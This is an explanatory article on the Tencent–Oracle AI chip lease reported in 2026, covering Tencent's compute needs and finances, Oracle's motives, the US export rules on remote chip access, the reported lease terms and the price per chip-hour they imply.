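# The Tencent–Oracle AI chip lease of 2026: terms, structure and cancellation

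## Renting AI chips abroad, and why Tencent and Oracle each wanted a deal

In 2026 Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging app WeChat, signed a five-year lease to use about 100,000 advanced AI chips in data centres that Oracle, an American software and cloud company, runs in South-East Asia. The Financial Times revealed the lease on 30 September, citing unnamed sources, and put its value at about $7 billion. On 4 November the newspaper reported that Oracle had cancelled it under pressure from the Trump administration.

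Neither company has confirmed any of this. Other outlets mostly relay the newspaper's two articles. *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal* (Dina, 2026) relays the first, and *Oracle cancels $7B Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) relays the second. The outlets differ in places. Dina wrote that Tencent had signed and was paying part of the price in advance, while *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (Business Standard, 2026) described a "proposed" deal. The background is better documented, because Tencent publishes detailed accounts and its executives had spent much of August explaining why they were buying so much computing power.

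### AI chips and cloud rental

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, a type of chip that Nvidia first made for video games). The model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training or using it consists almost entirely of multiplying and adding those numbers. An AI chip does thousands of these calculations at once, far more than an ordinary processor, and has fast memory close by to keep it supplied with data.

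Training means adjusting the parameters over and over until the model predicts its training data well. In round numbers (not Tencent's), a training run might take 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a modern chip manages about 4 × 10^14 of them per second in practice. One chip would need roughly 800 years to finish, and ten thousand chips sharing the work evenly would need about a month. Memory is another reason to use many chips. A model with a trillion parameters takes up something like 16 terabytes during training, including the bookkeeping for each parameter. Nvidia's H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so it takes more than 110 of them just to hold the model.

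The chips also have to sit close together. In the usual arrangement, each group of chips processes its own share of the data and calculates how the parameters should change. Then all the groups combine their results before any of them starts the next step. A training run repeats this exchange many thousands of times, and a slow link leaves expensive chips idle, so engineers connect them with very fast links in one building or on one campus. Training across distant sites is possible but harder. Running a finished model, called inference, is easier to spread across sites because a small group of chips can handle each request, and one user's request does not depend on another's.

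A cloud provider buys and houses the chips, supplies electricity, cooling, networking and repairs, and sells time on them. The customer's engineers send data and code over a network and retrieve the trained model the same way. The industry compares prices by the chip-hour, which is one chip available for one hour. Companies that do little besides rent out Nvidia chips are called neoclouds. Oracle rents out chips but also sells databases and business software.

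Distance from the customer matters little for training, because no user is waiting for a reply. Chinese companies had another reason to look abroad, because US export controls, which require a government licence to send certain goods and technology to certain countries or companies, kept Nvidia's best chips out of China. According to the Financial Times, the controls still allowed Chinese companies to rent such chips in other countries.

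### What Tencent needed the chips for

Tencent had an enormous audience but a weak position in AI models. After the August earnings call, The Next Web's *Tencent’s AI compute bill outgrew its cash flow* described it as the only one of China's biggest technology companies without a flagship model at the frontier. Alibaba had pledged more than $50 billion over three years for AI infrastructure, and Moonshot, a much smaller Chinese company, had matched industry leaders with its Kimi K3 model. Tencent had hedged by investing in the first outside funding round of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and building its V4 model into Tencent products.

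Tencent calls its own models Hunyuan, now shortened to Hy, and released the full version of Hy3 in July 2026. According to Tencent's *Announcement of the Results* (2026) for the second quarter, Hy3 has since ranked among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Heavy use can reflect a low price as much as quality, and Tencent itself called Hy3 a "stepping-stone" towards the state of the art. In its *2026 Second Quarter Results Presentation* (2026), it promised a successor with more parameters, Hy4, before the end of the year. It also planned to scale up reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model practises tasks and learns from its scores, and both plans require more chips.

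So do agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. An agent calls its model repeatedly during a task, so one request can use many times as much computing as a chat reply. Tencent sells WorkBuddy for office work and CodeBuddy for programming, and in the summer it began a small test of Xiaowei, an agent inside Weixin, the mainland Chinese version of WeChat. Weixin and WeChat together had 1.44 billion monthly users in June. Tencent's listed next steps for Xiaowei include getting more work out of each GPU and running part of the model on users' devices. A company with spare chips would have less reason to do either before a wide release.

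In the same presentation, Tencent said that revenue from AI services at Tencent Cloud, its division that rents computing to other businesses, was growing, "although we are still compute constrained".

### The shortage in China and the H200 deliveries

Tencent could not buy Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell generation, for its data centres in China because the US government did not allow Nvidia to sell them there. In December 2025 President Trump decided to allow sales of the H200, a chip from the previous generation, Hopper. Almost immediately, there were reports that Beijing would limit purchases.

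Beijing was slow to ease its ban on Nvidia chips. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reported that in July 2026 it was considering letting Chinese companies buy 200,000 H200s. This was less than half of what they had requested, which implies requests for more than 400,000. The first deliveries came in August. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had each received about 10,000 of the chips in the preceding weeks.

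On paper each company could have had far more. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put the US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 H200s per company, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. That meant Hong Kong, which cannot supply the power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Nvidia rates the H200 at up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw about 70 megawatts before counting the rest of the servers and the cooling. A condition that sounds like a matter of address therefore left most of the allowance hard to use. (The allowance happens to match the number of chips in the Oracle lease. The lease, however, covered chips that Dina, following the Financial Times, described as unavailable in China.)

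Chinese-made chips were an alternative, and Tencent backs one of their makers, Enflame, but the largest Chinese buyers still seem to want Nvidia's. In October, Reuters found that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a lesser Nvidia card, the RTX PRO 5500, and that Nvidia might fill only 5% to 10% of the orders (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*). The 3 million probably overstates real demand, because buyers who expect rationing often order more than they need. Even so, companies content with domestic chips are unlikely to have placed orders worth $35 billion. That makes it hard to accept, at least for the largest buyers, James's earlier view that the H200 arrived too late for Nvidia because domestic chips had already taken over the Chinese market.

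### The earlier rental through Datasection

By then Tencent had been renting chips abroad for some time. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Tencent was using Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a data centre near Osaka. Datasection, a Japanese company that had moved from marketing services into AI infrastructure the year before, owned the chips.

According to the newspaper's account, which Zuhair quotes in *China’s Tencent Gains Access to the “Banned” NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 AI Chips*, Datasection won more than $1.2 billion in contracts with "one large customer" for a significant portion of its 15,000 Blackwell chips. People familiar with the matter identified the customer as Tencent and said that it dealt with Datasection through a third party. Using an intermediary can keep the real user's name out of the chip owner's public statements. Neither Zuhair nor Benzinga, in *Tencent Taps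 Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips Through Japan Cloud Deal* (2025), names the third party.

Benzinga relayed that Tencent had contracted for most of Datasection's first batch of chips for three years, with optional extensions. If $1.2 billion covered all 15,000 chips for three years, the price would be roughly $80,000 per chip, or $3 per chip-hour. Tencent did not lease all of the chips and the contracts came to more than $1.2 billion, so the true rate was probably higher, unless the total also counted the extensions.

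Tencent told the Financial Times that it complied with all applicable laws and that its use of cloud services was "transparent and legal". A short-seller, an investor who profits when a share price falls, had questioned whether Datasection was following the rules, and Datasection's shares had dropped from their highs.

Zuhair reports that an analyst at the research firm Bernstein expected such rentals to continue even with the H200 on sale in China, because the chips available abroad were so much better. Tencent's difficulty was more the number of chips available. Datasection planned to expand to more than 100,000 processors across Japan, Australia and possibly Europe, but in December 2025 it had 15,000. Oracle's lease covered nearly seven times that number.

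### Tencent's second-quarter accounts

Tencent's results, published on 12 August 2026, show how heavily it was spending to overcome the shortage. Its capital expenditure, the money a company spends on long-lived assets, was 52.8 billion yuan ($7.8 billion) for April to June, 176% more than a year earlier and 65% more than in the previous quarter. Analysts had expected 32.1 billion, according to 万 (2026), in *腾讯Q2营收同比增长11%超预期*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Before the results, JPMorgan had already raised its full-year estimate to 200 billion yuan. Tencent had spent 84.7 billion by the end of June, so that estimate implied an average of nearly 58 billion in each of the two remaining quarters.

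Free cash flow is what remains of the cash from a company's operations after its capital expenditure. Tencent also subtracts what it pays for media content and for leases. In billions of yuan, the second quarter went like this:

52.7 (cash from operations) − 59.3 (capital expenditure payments) − 5.0 (media content) − 2.2 (leases) = −13.8

The capital expenditure here is higher than the 52.8 billion above because it counts the cash Tencent paid during the quarter, whichever period the spending belonged to. The shortfall of 13.8 billion yuan (about $2 billion) was the first in more than a decade according to the Financial Times, while Caixin, in *Tencent Shares Fall as AI Spending Squeezes Profit* (2026), dated the last one to 2019. Investors disliked the shortfall, and Tencent's shares fell more than 5% the next morning.

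John Lo, Tencent's chief financial officer, attributed the shortfall to heavy spending on AI infrastructure and to prepayments for compute, Dina reported. Press accounts tend to count the prepayments as capital expenditure, as the Wallstreetcn article does when it uses them to explain the 52.8 billion yuan. Tencent's own accounts deduct them from operating cash flow. Tencent reported that free cash flow would have been 37.6 billion yuan without the prepayments, instead of minus 13.8 billion. The difference is 51.4 billion yuan, or about $7.5 billion. Tencent therefore paid nearly as much in advance for computing in three months as it recorded in capital expenditure, so the capital expenditure figure alone leaves out about half of the combined outlay.

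Tencent named no suppliers alongside that figure, and "compute procurement" can cover both servers on order and rented capacity. The accounts don't link any of the money to Oracle, but they do show that advance payments of this size had become normal for Tencent. Long-term prepayments, deposits and other assets on its balance sheet also grew, from 24.5 billion yuan at the end of December to 91.2 billion at the end of June, which is consistent with paying in advance for deliveries or services more than a year away.

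Tencent could afford to pay a foreign supplier early. It held 511 billion yuan in cash and deposits against 453 billion of debt, and it paid shareholders a dividend of 41.6 billion in the same quarter.

According to Dina, Tencent executives told investors that the new computing power would go first to training bigger Hunyuan models and then to running them, and that Tencent Cloud could later rent it out. They were speaking of Tencent's computing as a whole, and nobody has reported a separate plan for the Oracle chips.

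Tencent's executives also presented renting out capacity as a fallback if its models failed. James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, said on the August call that Tencent could earn a decent return immediately by renting out all of its capacity, but expected "superior economic returns over the longer term" from building its own models. Martin Lau, the president, claimed only that in the worst case, which he did not expect, Tencent could rent the infrastructure out and recover its cost. This fallback depends on rental prices staying high. If Tencent's AI plans failed because overall demand for AI had fallen, other owners of AI chips would be looking for tenants at the same time.

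### Oracle's reasons

Oracle has not explained why it wanted Tencent as a customer, so its motives have to be inferred from its position. It was short of cash. Dina, citing Investor's Business Daily, noted that Oracle's free cash flow had been negative for several quarters because of its AI spending. Its shares had also fallen 29.5% in 2026 by the end of September. A company whose operations do not cover its building programme has to borrow, sell shares or get customers to pay early.

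Oracle's largest known contract did not yet help with that. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years. According to Li (2025), which relayed the report, the contract would start in 2027 and require 4.5 gigawatts of electrical capacity, about what four million homes use. Oracle had to build much of that capacity before the contract brought in revenue. The Tencent lease was much smaller, at $7 billion over five years, an average of $1.4 billion a year compared with $60 billion a year from OpenAI. But Tencent was to pay about 30% upfront, and its business did not depend on OpenAI's.

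The rental market favoured providers. According to *How to Price a GPU Loan*, an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, providers of one-year rentals sometimes demand as much as 100% of the contract value in advance. A large enough prepayment covers the full cost of the cluster, so the provider puts in none of its own money. Many smaller customers that only run models for others refuse to commit for more than a year, while AI developers will sign for three years or more. A customer willing to commit for five years and pay billions in advance was still unusual, and Tencent had the balance sheet to honour such a contract. Oracle therefore had reason to want Tencent as a customer even if others would have rented the chips.

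On 2 October 2024, Oracle also pledged at least $6.5 billion for a public cloud region, a group of facilities in one location, in Malaysia, as Lim (2024) reported in *Malaysia bags another cloud deal from U.S. Big Tech*. Amazon had promised to invest $6.2 billion there a few weeks earlier, and Microsoft and Google had also made multibillion-dollar commitments. Oracle said its investment would help customers in Malaysia modernise their software and adopt AI. But a provider with facilities in Malaysia can rent computing capacity to a company in Shenzhen as easily as to one in Kuala Lumpur, if the law permits it.

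Oracle had also served Chinese customers before. It has hosted the data of TikTok's American users since 2022. In June 2025 Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, in *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*, listed TikTok's owner ByteDance alongside OpenAI as a driver of Oracle's cloud growth. Oracle does not publish what ByteDance pays it, so the size of that business is uncertain. But a Chinese customer can make up much of a cloud provider's business. Dina noted from the filings of Nscale, a British cloud company, that ByteDance accounted for nearly 75% of its 2025 sales.

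## US export rules on the remote use of chips, 2022 to September 2026

When Tencent signed its lease, US export controls restricted where advanced AI chips could go and which companies could receive them, but put hardly any limit on who could use them over a network. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, concluded that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud is not subject to its regulations. It took the same position in 2014.

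BIS treated software similarly. A person abroad could use a controlled program on an American company's server, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley, which recounts this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that export controls did not bar data centres from serving customers in countries where the chips themselves would have needed a licence. This remained true until BIS changed the rules in November 2026.

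### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022 BIS released its first broad controls on AI chips. To tell AI chips from ordinary processors, it chose a score that combines speed with precision. The current version, total processing performance (TPP), is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992.

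The 2022 rule required a licence to send a chip to China if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second.

BIS closed this route in October 2023 by dropping the condition on link speed. Chips were now controlled if they scored at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with enough performance per square millimetre. The second test stopped companies from assembling the equivalent of one large chip out of several small ones. A band of weaker chips came under lighter controls. These changes matter little for the chips Tencent wanted, which score far above 4,800. The H200 scores about 15,800 and Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, about 36,000.

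The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to most countries in three BIS country groups. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Groups D:1 and D:4 cover countries that raise concerns about national security or missile technology, such as Vietnam and Saudi Arabia. Malaysia and Singapore are in none of the three groups.

From 17 November 2023, BIS required a licence to send these chips anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau. It added this rule because restrictions based only on destination would have let a company like Tencent set up a subsidiary in Malaysia and buy the chips there.

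The test applied to companies that received chips. BIS knew that Chinese developers could rent chips instead. In the same rule, it expressed concern about cloud providers and asked for public comment on what to do, but it did not restrict rentals.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued a much larger rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended the licence requirement for the most powerful chips to the whole world, with exceptions for trusted countries and companies. It also introduced a control on the weights, or trained parameters, of certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private.

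For certain transactions, the rule also required the recipient to certify that it would not transfer chips outside a group of favoured destinations, and renting out access to the chips counted as a transfer. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, lists 18 such destinations, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom but not Malaysia or Singapore.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. They never had to, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May that it would withdraw the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance* reports that BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice of withdrawal and a replacement.

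The formal notice took 18 months. In the meantime the worldwide licence requirement was still in the regulations, so an American company that shipped chips to Malaysia without a licence in the summer of 2026 was relying on BIS's promise not to apply it. Baker McKenzie (2026) reported that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had found that year that BIS had not completed the notices to Congress and to the GAO's own head that the non-enforcement policy required.

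The withdrawal also caused confusion about the headquarters test. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule had moved that test into the same section as the new worldwide requirement. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters could wonder whether the older test still applied. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, Leonard and Young, 2026) traces the test's move between the two sections.

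On 31 May 2026, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS said that the test still applied. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* noted that nobody knew how many chips had reached Chinese companies' foreign operations during the year when this was in doubt. In its frequently asked questions (2026), updated on 17 June, BIS added that the guidance also covered servers and other products containing the chips, which matters because data centres buy their chips inside servers.

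"Until further notice", the May guidance did not require "bona fide" data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules to stop using or servicing their chips. Baker McKenzie pointed out that BIS had not defined a bona fide operator, and advised operators to reassess their obligations whenever they took on a new customer, added capacity or changed their services. A lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent would clearly have called for such a reassessment.

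### Training models for Chinese customers

On the day it withdrew the Diffusion Rule, BIS also published a policy statement about training AI models for Chinese companies. It is the document closest to the Tencent lease, and easy to misread as a general ban. BIS (2025) listed three activities that may need a licence:

- sending advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train models for a company with its headquarters in China or another D:5 country, or in Macau;
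- transferring chips that a cloud provider already has, within the same country, for the same purpose;
- providing support or services, as a "U.S. person", that may help such training.

All three also require the exporter, provider or US person to have "knowledge" that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Training a chatbot for a Chinese company does not meet that condition.

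Under the regulations, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge from a company's conscious disregard of the facts. BIS warned companies against "self-blinding", meaning deliberately avoiding information that would create a duty to apply for a licence. It also warned that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List, which imposes extra licence requirements, for training such models even if they had broken no rule.

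In separate guidance to exporters the same month, BIS listed warning signs, including a cloud provider that could not or would not affirm that its users were not headquartered in China. An exporter that sees a warning sign must investigate before shipping, but the sign does not prove a violation, and the exporter could investigate a Chinese user and find nothing that required a licence.

### The January 2026 rule on the H200

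President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China became a regulation on 15 January 2026. Until then, BIS had reviewed applications to send such chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, but the B200 exceeds both limits.

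The conditions required an American laboratory to test samples from the shipments, limited sales to China and Macau to half of the product's US sales, and required the exporter to show that American customers would not wait longer for their orders.

Applicants also had to name any remote users located in, or belonging to companies from, eight listed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The recipient had to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. BIS therefore already asked about remote users, but only in applications to ship chips to China or Macau, which an American company equipping its own data centre in Malaysia did not have to file.

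### A worked case: chips in Malaysia, a user in Shenzhen

The following hypothetical case illustrates how the rules applied before November 2026. An American cloud company buys Blackwell chips, puts them in its own data centre in Malaysia or Singapore, and rents them to a Chinese company whose engineers work in Shenzhen. The Chinese company uses the chips to train a commercial model.

1. The cloud company ships the servers to Malaysia. The chips are well above the performance threshold, so the need for a licence depends on the destination and the recipient. Malaysia and Singapore are outside the three country groups, and the recipient's ultimate parent is American. The Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement is still in the regulations, but BIS is not enforcing it. In practice the company needs no licence.

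2. Its staff install the servers and keep them running. The chips have the same owner, and they stay where they are. No licence.

3. The customer logs in from Shenzhen and starts training. On BIS's reading of 2009 and 2014, the customer is receiving computing capacity, which the regulations do not cover. It has not received a chip, so the headquarters test does not apply. No licence.

4. The customer downloads the finished model to China. The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights might have been relevant to some models, but BIS never enforced it. No licence.

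The third step is the most legally uncertain. The headquarters test, as BIS worded it in May 2026, covers chips that are "for" companies based in China. Chips bought to fill one Chinese customer's order are arguably for that customer, whoever owns them. Transfers inside a country raise a related problem, because BIS defines them as a change in end use or end user. A customer that has a whole cluster to itself for five years could plausibly be called the end user.

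BIS's later conduct mostly counts against this reading. When it restricted remote access in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it created a separate licence requirement, which it described as a "logical extension of existing controls". It would hardly have needed an extension if the old rules already covered ordinary rentals. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) found that BIS made "contestable" assertions in the same document about the legal status of earlier deployments that served Chinese companies remotely. The rental was probably lawful when the two companies signed it, though a provider could not be certain that BIS would always agree.

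The answer changes if the customer takes possession. If the cloud company sold the servers to the customer's Malaysian subsidiary, the headquarters test would apply and BIS would presume denial, even for an H200. The same H200 shipped from the United States straight to Shenzhen would get case-by-case review. (If someone sent it on from Malaysia to Shenzhen, BIS would presume denial again.) The rules in force from January to early November 2026 produced these results for a commercial customer based in China:

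| Chip | Rented in an American company's Malaysian data centre | Bought by the customer's Malaysian subsidiary | Shipped from the United States to the customer in Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | No licence in practice | Licence needed, presumption of denial | Licence needed, case-by-case review |
| B200 | No licence in practice | Licence needed, presumption of denial | Licence needed, presumption of denial |

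Tencent could therefore rent a B200 in Malaysia without anyone applying for a licence, but it was very unlikely to get permission to own one anywhere outside the United States. Patrizio (2026), in *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent*, made the same connection in October: the controls mainly targeted shipment and transfer, and the lease involved no shipment to China and, as far as anyone has reported, no transfer of the machines to Tencent.

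Knowledge of a military use can also create a licence requirement at any stage, and the cloud company could not avoid this by declining to ask. If it learned before shipping that the customer would train a model for Chinese military intelligence, the shipment could need a licence. If it learned this after the chips were running, switching them to that work could count as a transfer within Malaysia. Its American engineers could also need permission to keep supporting the customer, because the third item in the 2025 statement covers services.

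The statement names weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, rather than military use in general. A customer doing payroll for an army unit would not obviously fall under it, although other rules on military customers might apply. The US Defense Department had put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, which Tencent called a mistake. The listing did not by itself create an export licence requirement, but it gave a careful provider a reason to ask Tencent more questions than it would ask a Chinese retailer.

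### Proposals to close the gap

The first serious proposal, which BIS made in January 2024, would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would also have had to check their customers. The rules would mainly have informed the government about rentals to Chinese companies, including those made through an intermediary, as Tencent's rental from Datasection was. They would not have banned these rentals. BIS does not appear to have finalised the proposal by September 2026.

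A bill in Congress, the *Remote Access Security Act*, would go further by adding remote access to the activities covered by the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind most of BIS's powers. The 2018 act covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. According to BillTrack50's summary, the House version of the bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if that use poses a serious national security risk.

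The bill would give the Commerce Department power to regulate such access. BIS would still have to write a rule before any rental needed a licence, so passing the bill would not by itself have stopped the Oracle lease.

The bill had unusually broad support. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 51 votes to 0 on 9 April 2025, two days after its introduction, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, with 39 members not voting, according to The Lobby. The House used a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority.

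The legislation stalled in the Senate. Republican Dave McCormick and Democrat Ron Wyden had introduced a companion bill there on 17 December 2025, joined by Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Chris Coons. Both bills went to the Senate Banking Committee, where they remained in June 2026, according to CongressDocket and WTFVote. Neither appears to have become law by the end of September.

On 26 June 2026, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, introduced a more modest bill, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS, *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act*, 2026). Voluntary reporting would have done little about a customer like Tencent, because Oracle knew who the customer was and, on the facts reported, Tencent's use was open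 and lawful.

AsiaAI.FYI's *U.S. Cloud Export Controls* (2026), relaying a Korean report in late August, said that the Commerce Department was meanwhile preparing its own rule to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, with the text due in the autumn. If the report was correct, there was public warning of a change a month before the Tencent lease became known.

Export controls were also politically contested that September. When Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping, Senate Democrats including Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference to pressure Trump over the meeting, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

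### The case for controlling remote access, and the case against

McCormick and Wyden argued that the 2018 act does not explicitly address remote access, and that this leaves a gap in national security now that so much computing takes place in the cloud (Senator McCormick's office, 2025). IANS quoted Gottheimer as saying that China should not be able to dodge the controls "by simply renting what they can't buy".

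The argument is strong given the aim of the controls, which is to limit the computing power available to Chinese AI developers. A training run gives the same result whether the developer owns the chips or rents them. If it is dangerous for Tencent to own 100,000 Blackwell chips in Shenzhen, it is probably also dangerous for Tencent to use them in Malaysia for five years.

Supporters of the existing rules can reply that a rental keeps the chips under American control. The provider can cut off a customer that breaks the rules, which a seller cannot do, and the fees go to an American company. This argument has some merit, but cutting off access only prevents further training and does not recover the models already in China. The provider also needs a reason to cut a customer off. It can see how many chips the customer is using and for how long, but often not what the resulting model is for, and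 the existing rules on military intelligence depend on that knowledge.

The best-known objection to regulating the cloud came from Oracle. In January 2025, shortly before BIS released the Diffusion Rule, executive vice-president Ken Glueck attacked the plan in a blog post, *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*. He argued that it would bring ordinary cloud computing under export regulation worldwide, shrink the market for American chip and cloud companies, and push other countries towards Chinese suppliers. Allied governments and other AI companies also objected, and Mondaq summarises their concern as a loss of competitiveness and innovation.

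Glueck was objecting to a worldwide licensing system, and some of his objections are weaker against a control aimed only at Chinese customers. A Malaysian bank renting chips from Oracle would not be affected. Chinese suppliers were also poorly placed to replace American ones in 2026, when China's largest technology companies were still trying to order Nvidia cards by the million. The cost to providers is harder to dismiss. Oracle had a direct commercial interest in the question, and a rule against large rentals to Chinese companies would affect the few customers able to pay billions of dollars in advance.

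## The terms reported on 30 September 2026 and the price they imply

Every public figure for the lease comes from one Financial Times article by Zijing Wu. According to Dina's account of the article, Tencent had signed a five-year lease, worth about $7 billion, for about 100,000 advanced AI chips in several Oracle data centres in South-East Asia. Tencent was paying about 30% upfront, and the deal was its largest overseas lease with an American cloud provider.

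Together these figures imply a price of about $1.60 per chip-hour. That is low for chips that Chinese companies were struggling to get at all, so the figures may not fully support the calculation.

### How firm the terms are

Wu's sources were people familiar with the matter. อินโฟเควสท์ (2026), the Thai news agency InfoQuest, reported that there were two. It is not public whether they worked for Tencent, Oracle or someone else. Reuters' *China’s Tencent leases 100,000 chips from Oracle to accelerate AI push* (2026) summarised Wu's article the same day and added that Reuters could not immediately verify it. The Next Web, which published Dina's account, had not verified it either. On 9 October Patrizio wrote that neither company had publicly confirmed the agreement.

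Other outlets' articles repeat Wu's, so their agreement does not make the figures more certain. Differences in their wording are more useful because they show which terms are imprecise.

Every report that gives the lease's length or upfront payment has the same figures, five years and 30%. Reports differ on the number of chips. Most outlets wrote "about 100,000", but EconoTimes' *Oracle Drops Proposed $7 Billion Tencent AI Chip Lease After U.S. Concerns* (2026), published the day after the cancellation became public, gives "as many as 100,000". If 100,000 was the maximum, Tencent might have received fewer.

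The $7 billion is an estimate. *騰訊據報從甲骨文租用10萬枚AI晶片*, a short report in the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報), describes it as the expected value of the agreement, while *砸鍋賣鐵也要拚AI！騰訊簽史上最大約租雲端算力 鉅額財務壓力也沒在怕* (2026), from the Taiwanese broadcaster SET (三立新聞網), puts the value at more than $7 billion. It is unclear who made the estimate, or whether it was the minimum Tencent had to pay or a forecast of its total payments. The two can differ considerably in cloud contracts, since a customer may commit to a minimum and then pay extra for storage and data transfer.

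The Hong Kong report also describes Tencent as renting the data centres, while the others describe it as renting chips inside them. This is probably loose wording, because the export rules would have kept Tencent from filling rented buildings with its own advanced chips.

The 30% upfront payment on $7 billion comes to $2.1 billion. Patrizio says Tencent was to pay the remaining $4.9 billion over the five years, but does not say in what instalments. The outlets also differ on whether Tencent had paid anything yet. Dina wrote that it "is paying" the 30%, while Patrizio wrote that it "would pay".

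Dina and Patrizio limit the claim about size to American cloud providers, while อินโฟเควสท์ calls the contract Tencent's largest overseas lease of any kind. Both may be right, because Tencent's earlier rental from Datasection in Japan was much smaller.

### When Tencent signed

Dina wrote that Tencent signed the deal "this year", which puts the signing between 1 January and 30 September 2026. The Thai report narrows that range. Citing the Financial Times, it says the rent affected Tencent's free cash flow in the second quarter, so Tencent must have paid something by the end of June. 三立新聞網 says the upfront payment turned free cash flow negative.

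Tencent's free cash flow for the quarter was minus 13.8 billion yuan, or minus $2.06 billion at Dina's exchange rate, which seems consistent with the upfront payment of about $2.1 billion. Without that payment, free cash flow would have been close to zero.

But the match proves little, because any other 14 billion yuan of spending in the same quarter would explain the shortfall equally well. Tencent's prepayments for computing came to about 51.4 billion yuan in those three months, so a payment of that size to Oracle would have made up little more than a quarter of them. *腾讯Q2自由现金流转负138亿元，AI算力预付款成主因* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), notes that Tencent did not disclose the contracts behind the prepayments.

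ServerNews' *Oracle отказалась от облачной ИИ-сделки с Tencent, лишившись многомиллиардного контракта* (2026), a Russian article that cites the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics, implies a later signing date, because it says the deal ended only a few weeks after the companies signed it. Stan and others relayed the cancellation on 4 November, so the companies would have signed in September or October. If Wu was right on 30 September that Tencent had already signed, October is impossible. Most likely, someone counted from the day the lease became public, five weeks before the cancellation became public.

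A signing in the first half of 2026 therefore looks more likely than one in September. This is uncertain because the evidence is two second-hand reports of one newspaper's remark about cash flow, and companies sometimes pay a deposit under a preliminary agreement before they sign the final contract. Outlets that called the deal "proposed" after the cancellation may have meant that there was no final contract, although Reuters on 30 September and Dina two days later both reported that Tencent had signed one.

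### The price per chip-hour

The basic calculation assumes that Tencent would have had all 100,000 chips for the whole five years:

100,000 chips × 5 years × 8,760 hours a year = 4.38 billion chip-hours

$7 billion ÷ 4.38 billion chip-hours = $1.60 per chip-hour

That is $70,000 per chip over the full term, or $14,000 a year. The calculation includes idle hours because a customer that reserves chips for years normally pays whether it uses them or not. If Tencent had kept its chips busy 80% of the time, each hour of use would have cost $2.00.

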